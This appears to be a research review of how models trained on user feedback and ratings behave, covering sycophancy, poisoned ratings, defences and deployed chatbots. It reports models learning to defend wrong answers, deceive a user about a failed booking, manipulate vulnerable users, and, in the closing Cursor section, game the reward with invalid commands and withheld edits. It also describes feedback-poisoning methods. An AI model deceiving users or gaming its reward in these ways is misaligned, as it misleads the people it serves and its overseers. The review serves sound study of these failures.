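| Source of the training reward | Rise in answers judged correct | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
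| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed, but they became better at defending wrong answers, using invented statistics, selective quotation and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and lacked the errors people usually look for. In one case, the trained model's faulty program passed every test the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the faulty program from before training.

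The evaluators did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They might have caught more errors with more time or better tools, and the models are small and old. But after training on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that evaluators did not accept fell from 53% to 30%, so another round of feedback from the same people would give the model fewer justified objections to learn from.

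*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes how training enlarges a small bias. In an idealised version of preference training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(*tr*), where *r* is its reward and *t* is the strength of training. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time with users who believe Melbourne is the capital of Australia. If the reward model scores agreement one point above correction, the model will agree 40% of the time at *t* = 1 and 83% at *t* = 3, even though the raters' bias stays the same. A model that never agreed before training would be unaffected, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

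Shapira and colleagues tested how common such biases are. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several new answers to each prompt and picked the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on those prompts but less often on the others, so the same training pressure can also favour correct answers.

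Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because an independent rater is less likely to share the asker's mistake.

A well-informed majority may not outvote such users, because a model can learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a form of preference training that needs only a thumbs up or down on single answers. In a setting that resembled therapy, most users approved of sound advice, but 2% approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit. The users' messages contained clues to their character, and the trained model encouraged the harmful habit in the 2% while still advising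 everyone else properly.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Behaviour that appears with only one user in fifty is hard to detect in an average over many users.

In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user who could not see that the booking tool had failed. Simulated users gave poor ratings when told about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and chose situations in which they expected the worst behaviour to earn the best ratings. The experiments therefore show that training on exploitable feedback can produce harmful behaviour, but not how much of this feedback real users give.

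### False ratings given on purpose

Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving false feedback so that a model trained on it learns something false. In most earlier experiments, the attacker could write or alter the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only send messages and rate the replies, as an ordinary user can. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback and trained a model on both.

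The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted after training on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them supplied by the attacker. Before training, it chose the false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time.

| What the false ratings promoted | Training method | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | KTO | 51–65% | Little effect |
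| An invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |
| False financial news | KTO | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure program code | KTO | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly moved, so a developer who ran only that test would not have noticed.

In the tests with financial news, the number of false ratings mattered more than their share. One hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect, and when the researchers mixed the false ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is about other subjects and doesn't counteract them. In the earlier formula, *ε* may be tiny across the whole dataset but 100% on the attacker's subject.

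Other work links the effect to the poisoned share of the data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites results from a benchmark called PoisonBench, in which the effect grew with the logarithm of that share. The two findings may be compatible, since the number and share of poisoned examples rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

The results are much less alarming for open-ended questions, which are what people normally ask a chatbot. A multiple-choice test makes the model pick between a true statement and a false one, so a modest shift in probability can change the result. When asked an open question about the same subject, the model nearly always answered as it had before training. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were false, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. The training method also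 mattered. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to those with KTO, but the two figures, 11% and 51%, are far apart.

Insecure code was the exception, probably because the model could already write it. Ratings made an existing behavior more common, which is easier than teaching a new fact. When the researchers dropped the restriction and wrote false examples about the invented animal directly into the training data, the model repeated the claim in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can evidently teach a falsehood, and ordinary users are limited mainly by how little control they have over the training data.

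Hillel and colleagues ran these attacks on two open models with 7 billion weights, without any company's own screening to block them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that larger models do not inherently resist poisoned preference data and often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly, though that finding comes from attackers who could alter the data directly. Estimates of how much false data an attacker needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that succeeded by changing 0.3 to 0.5% of the preference data, while *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add data may need a large amount.

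### Defences and what they miss

The dependence on numbers suggests limiting how much one user can contribute. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that under an existing method for combining people's preferences, a single rater who misreports can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Their alternative estimates a separate reward function for each rater and takes the median of each component across raters, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. If four raters give some feature of an answer the values 1, 2, 2 and 3 and a fifth, dishonest rater gives it 100, the mean is 21.6 and the median is 2.

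The median rule removes most of the incentive to lie, but not all of it. A rule that removed it completely could produce an outcome *k* times worse than the best possible one, where *k* is the number of raters. The median rule also needs many varied ratings from each person, and many chatbot users rate very little. It counts someone with fifty accounts as fifty people. It also doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

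Filters try to remove bad feedback. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the pairs with a confident verdict helped against some kinds of random error, but keeping the model closer to its starting point did not help and sometimes hurt. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 20 to 25% of human labels that differed from a model's. The win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on chat replies and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries, so the model's labels were apparently right more often than the human labels they replaced. *SAFER* describes a filter that uses a reward model's internal features to find suspicious pairs.

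These filters work best on errors that a model can already recognise. When the filtering model is wrong, a user's correction looks much like a lie, and the filter may discard both. Filters aimed at random errors can also miss a deliberate campaign. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes defences against targeted attacks as a research gap, and proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, whoever reversed them.

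Williams and colleagues tested two defences in their experiments with exploitable users. Mixing in safety training data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the total, but it improved scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in several settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the ticket but, because it was still rewarded for good ratings, learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather.

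Inspecting the finished model is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on models that had learned, through ordinary training on human approval, to mislead people.

Checking answers against the truth addresses the cause more directly. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. In the booking task, checking whether the user ended up with a ticket would have penalised both the lie and the remark about the weather.

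The difficulty is establishing what is true. Wen and colleagues had answers that several readers had agreed on without a time limit, and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, but this requires someone to establish that the belief is false and a reliable way to detect agreement. They have not yet tested the penalty in a full training run. Reference works can settle a claim about Australia's capital. They are less help with an invented animal, which may not appear in any source, even one debunking it, or with a shop's new opening hours, which a customer may know before they are published.

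## Public chatbots that were trained on their users' feedback

Most experiments on mistaken and dishonest feedback use simulated users. Several companies have trained public systems on the reactions of real users and published accounts of what happened. These are case reports, in which a company usually changes several things at once, chooses what to measure, and may not keep any users on the old version for comparison. None of the accounts below reports whether a chatbot's factual answers became more accurate.

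### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was repeating users' offensive messages and then producing its own. Microsoft took it offline and apologised.

It is unclear how much Tay learned from its users. A program that repeats whatever people send it will repeat insults without learning anything. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability but did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). A spokesperson told eWeek only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Users' messages may have changed the model's weights, gone into a store of phrases that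 Tay reused, or just steered individual conversations. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay on a small group of users, but neither step prepared it for an organised group on the first day. The case provides no evidence about factual corrections.

### A chatbot that asked for corrections

Facebook, now Meta, worked for several years on chatbots that learn from user feedback. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described the first, called the self-feeding chatbot. After each message from the user, a small model estimated how satisfied the user was. If the user seemed satisfied, the message became an example for the chatbot to imitate, since in small talk both sides say similar things. If not, the chatbot replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. The researchers then retrained the chatbot on both kinds of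 example.

The users were crowdworkers paid to make small talk. In the test, the chatbot had to pick the reply a person had actually given from 20 candidates. A chatbot trained on about 131,000 examples of human conversation picked the right reply 44.7% of the time, and adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised this to 46.3%. When the chatbot started with only 20,000 human examples, the same additions raised its score from 30.3% to 39.7%.

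About 20,000 corrections, given in answer to the chatbot's question, improved it as much as imitating 60,000 messages from satisfied users, even though nearly half of the corrections were not usable replies as written. One read "answer the question about having children!" Hancock and colleagues suggest that corrections helped more because each one addressed a mistake the chatbot had made. They also tried training the chatbot on its own replies, keeping only those that seemed to have satisfied the user. Its score fell from 44.7% to 40.4%, so replies that drew no complaint were evidently poor examples to train on.

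The users' reactions also identified the chatbot's mistakes with fewer false alarms than its own uncertainty did. The satisfaction model flagged 84% of the bad replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were bad. A rule based on the chatbot's uncertainty flagged nearly all the bad replies, but only 39% of the replies it flagged were bad.

This was a proper experiment, because the researchers trained otherwise similar models with and without the feedback. But the score measures how well the chatbot matches human small talk, where "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross" can both be good answers. Paid crowdworkers also have little reason to sabotage a chatbot.

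### The public release of BlenderBot 3

In August 2022 Meta opened a much larger chatbot to any adult in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion weights that could search the internet and store notes about its users. People could give each reply a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs down, a menu offered reasons, but a single option, "Nonsensical / Incorrect", covered both gibberish and false statements, so the data cannot separate the two. Meta planned to retrain the chatbot on large batches of saved chats rather than have it learn during conversations.

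Before the release, Meta's researchers used two smaller chatbots, which also searched the internet, to compare several kinds of feedback from crowdworkers. The table shows how often people judged the retrained chatbots' replies to be good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Thumbs up or down | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Comments in the user's own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
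| A better final reply | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| A correction to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| A correction to the failed step, plus thumbs | 47.0% | 59.1% |

The steps were writing a search query, picking out information from the results, and composing the reply. Correcting a bad search query helped more than supplying the right reply, perhaps because better searching carries over to other questions. Few members of the public could give this feedback, since they would have to open a separate view to see what the chatbot had searched for. Meta used corrections to these steps to train the version it released. Feedback on the small chatbots also helped the large one.

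### Telling helpers from trolls

Many visitors to the site behaved differently from the crowdworkers. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had crowdworkers judge 527 messages that users had sent to BlenderBot 3. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, and the rest were off topic, nonsensical, incorrect or poor in some other way. These figures describe users' messages, not their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and someone who insults a chatbot may still rate its replies honestly.

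Ju and colleagues divide users into helpers and trolls. Their detection method relies on the assumption that a troll will misbehave more than once. It has four steps:

1. Split the users' labelled examples into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the others and have it predict the missing labels.
3. Discard everything from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
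4. From the remaining users, discard only the individual labels that disagree.

They tested this on a small artificial task in which a model learns to recognise offensive messages from 200 labelled examples, about ten per user. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so if half of the users are trolls, about 40% of all labels are wrong. The table gives the trained model's error rate on clean test data.

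| Who supplied the labels | No filter | Filter on labels only | Filter on users and labels | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half trolls, who mostly reverse labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half trolls, who mostly label at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Half trolls, who mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half "gaslight" trolls | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

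Filtering labels by looking at a user's whole record helped against most trolls and did little harm when there were none. Against trolls who reversed labels, the filter caught 83% of the wrong labels, but nearly half of the labels it threw out were correct. Ju and colleagues compared the filters only when none or half of the users were trolls. They also varied the share of wrong labels without a filter. The error rate rose steadily until, with half of the labels wrong, the model did no better than chance.

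No filter worked against "gaslight" trolls, who submit only subtly offensive messages and always mark them as safe. No helper has labelled similar messages correctly, so the model in step 2 has no correct examples to learn from, and filtering gave worse results than leaving the data alone. False ratings about an obscure subject would cause the same problem for a chatbot. Step 3 may also discard all of an expert's feedback if they mostly report errors that other users miss, because they will often disagree with the predictions.

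In a test on real messages to BlenderBot 3, considering a user's other messages also made it easier to detect a poor message from that user. The test did not check whether users' ratings were honest.

### Retraining on the public's conversations

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the saved chats to build a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, in which 31% of users had rated at least one reply. To check the ratings, they had three crowdworkers judge each of several thousand replies and took the majority verdict.

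| What the user did | Share of replies that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers judged about half of the replies that drew a thumbs down to be good, when the replies are weighted by how often users chose each reason. The same figures imply that users gave a thumbs down to only about 5.8% of the bad replies and roughly 1.2% of the good ones, a ratio of nearly 5. That is higher than the ratios for lay readers of medical answers or for WildChat users, but the ratio for factual errors is probably lower, because most people can tell when a reply is off topic. Even with a ratio of nearly 5, if 95% of the chatbot's replies had been good, only about a fifth of the thumbs-down ratings would have been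 justified.

The public's ratings were less useful than a smaller number of paid ones. Xu and colleagues trained reward models to tell good replies from bad. A model trained on 94,428 ratings from users was right 80.7% of the time, or 82.0% after a filter removed unreliable users. A model trained on 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers was right 88.8% of the time, and one trained on both sets 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test replies, which favours the models trained on their judgements.

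Xu and colleagues then compared ways of training a small version of the chatbot. Adding what users had written to the training data made it worse. Training directly on the thumbs ratings brought no significant gain, because so few replies had any. Training a reward model on those ratings, then using it to label all the other replies in the logs, raised the share of replies that scored as good from 83.3% to 89.5%. A reward model also trained on crowdworker and safety data raised it to 90.4%, but that model both supplied the training labels and graded the result.

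For the full-size chatbot, the researchers repeated the process three times. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original model's replies to be good, and that share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. On the public site, the share of replies that drew a thumbs up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, and the share that drew a thumbs down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%.

Results were mixed for nonsensical replies, the category closest to factual error. Crowdworkers called 4.6% of the old model's replies nonsensical and 2.5% of the new model's, but users' complaints of this kind rose from 0.38% to 0.52% of replies. Xu and colleagues caution that the numbers from users are small.

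The crowdworkers compared both models on the same 213 conversations, so the retraining as a whole did make the replies better liked. How much the public's feedback contributed is unknown, because the training also used crowdworkers' labels, safety data and hand-written rules for spotting repetition and bad punctuation. The live figures, from 957 conversations, are weaker evidence because the mix of visitors could have changed between versions. Xu and colleagues had already seen the mix change. People who arrived through a small advertising test before the launch were much less hostile than those who came after the press coverage.

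### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after giving users' ratings a larger role in its training. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every chat. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

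In its fuller account, published on 2 May, OpenAI names several causes. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish a test of the update without the ratings reward, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

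Automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone, and none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

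The A/B test had a comparison group, but its measure was weak because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had just rewarded.

OpenAI's accounts describe sycophancy but give no figures for factual accuracy before or after the update. Accuracy may well have fallen in chats where users were mistaken, but outsiders can't tell by how much, or whether answers to neutral questions changed.

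OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI did not promise in either statement to stop training on ratings, and its data policy allows such training.

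In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. OpenAI's account doesn't include such a comparison.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Heavy | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

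Replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The retrained versions therefore ended conversations more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users had put hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, many of them in chats about companionship or personal writing, but training applied what users liked in those replies to everyone's conversations.

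### Systems in which use checks the answer

A user who asks a voice assistant for a song knows at once whether the right one is playing. Feedback on such requests is more reliable than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a factual answer, because the user needs no expertise to judge the result.

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon's Alexa learned from people who rephrased their requests. For example, someone says "play imagine dragons", Alexa transcribes it as "play maj and dragons" and finds nothing, and the person tries again more clearly. The researchers collected three months of such sequences from millions of customers. They counted a sequence as a failure if the user interrupted Alexa or gave up after an error, and as a success otherwise.

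For a request *s* that often fails, the system looks for a later request *t* that tends to rescue it. Each candidate gets the score

*P*(success | *t*) × ∑ₙ *P*ₙ(*t* | *s*)

where *P*ₙ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that a user who starts with *s* arrives at *t* after *n* further requests. Suppose that "play maj and dragons" never succeeds, that 60% of the people whose request Alexa hears this way go on to "play imagine dragons", and that 90% of those who reach it are content with the result. The score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, well above zero, so Alexa will treat the faulty request as the better one from then on, for all customers.

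In a live A/B test of more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced failures by over 30%. Three months after the release, about 12 rewrites significantly improved customers' results for every one that worsened them. A follow-up, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), describes a version that covers six languages and learns from new feedback every day. This version reduced failures in German by 22.7%.

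These are item fixes. Alexa stores each one as a pair, such as "play babe shark" and "play baby shark", and looks it up when the same request comes in again. Ponnusamy and colleagues also trained a model on people's rephrasings so that it could repair requests nobody had made before. This attempt to generalise from corrections was much less accurate. On 5,679 requests, annotators judged 93.4% of the stored rewrites to be right but only 55.2% of the model's. The model could not recognise requests that already worked, so it could spoil them.

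Users sometimes rephrase a request because they are settling for something else. The system learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for "carter four", a different album, possibly because the first had been unavailable for a time and people had asked for the other instead. Amazon compares failure rates with and without each rewrite, and removes rewrites that increase failures. This method is harder to extend to factual questions, because if Alexa gives a wrong date and the user believes it, the exchange counts as a success.

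Programmers check code suggestions by using them, but acceptance alone is a poor measure of quality. GitHub originally trained Copilot, its coding assistant, to get as many suggestions accepted as possible. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how much accepted code programmers keep, and says its new model increased that amount by 20%.

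The code editor Cursor trains on acceptance too, but penalises suggestions that users reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

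so the model should speak only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day for such suggestions, and it can release a retrained model and collect new reactions within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model seems mainly to have learned when to keep quiet. That is useful to a programmer, but it is not evidence that the model writes better code.

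*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system at Cursor for Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions as often as every five hours and runs each new version through a set of coding tests before release, which guards against some of the harm that misleading feedback could do. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays in place is a better measure of its quality than a thumbs up. But Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, and a bug can take much longer to appear.

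Composer also learned to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. At first, Cursor excluded from the training data any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward.
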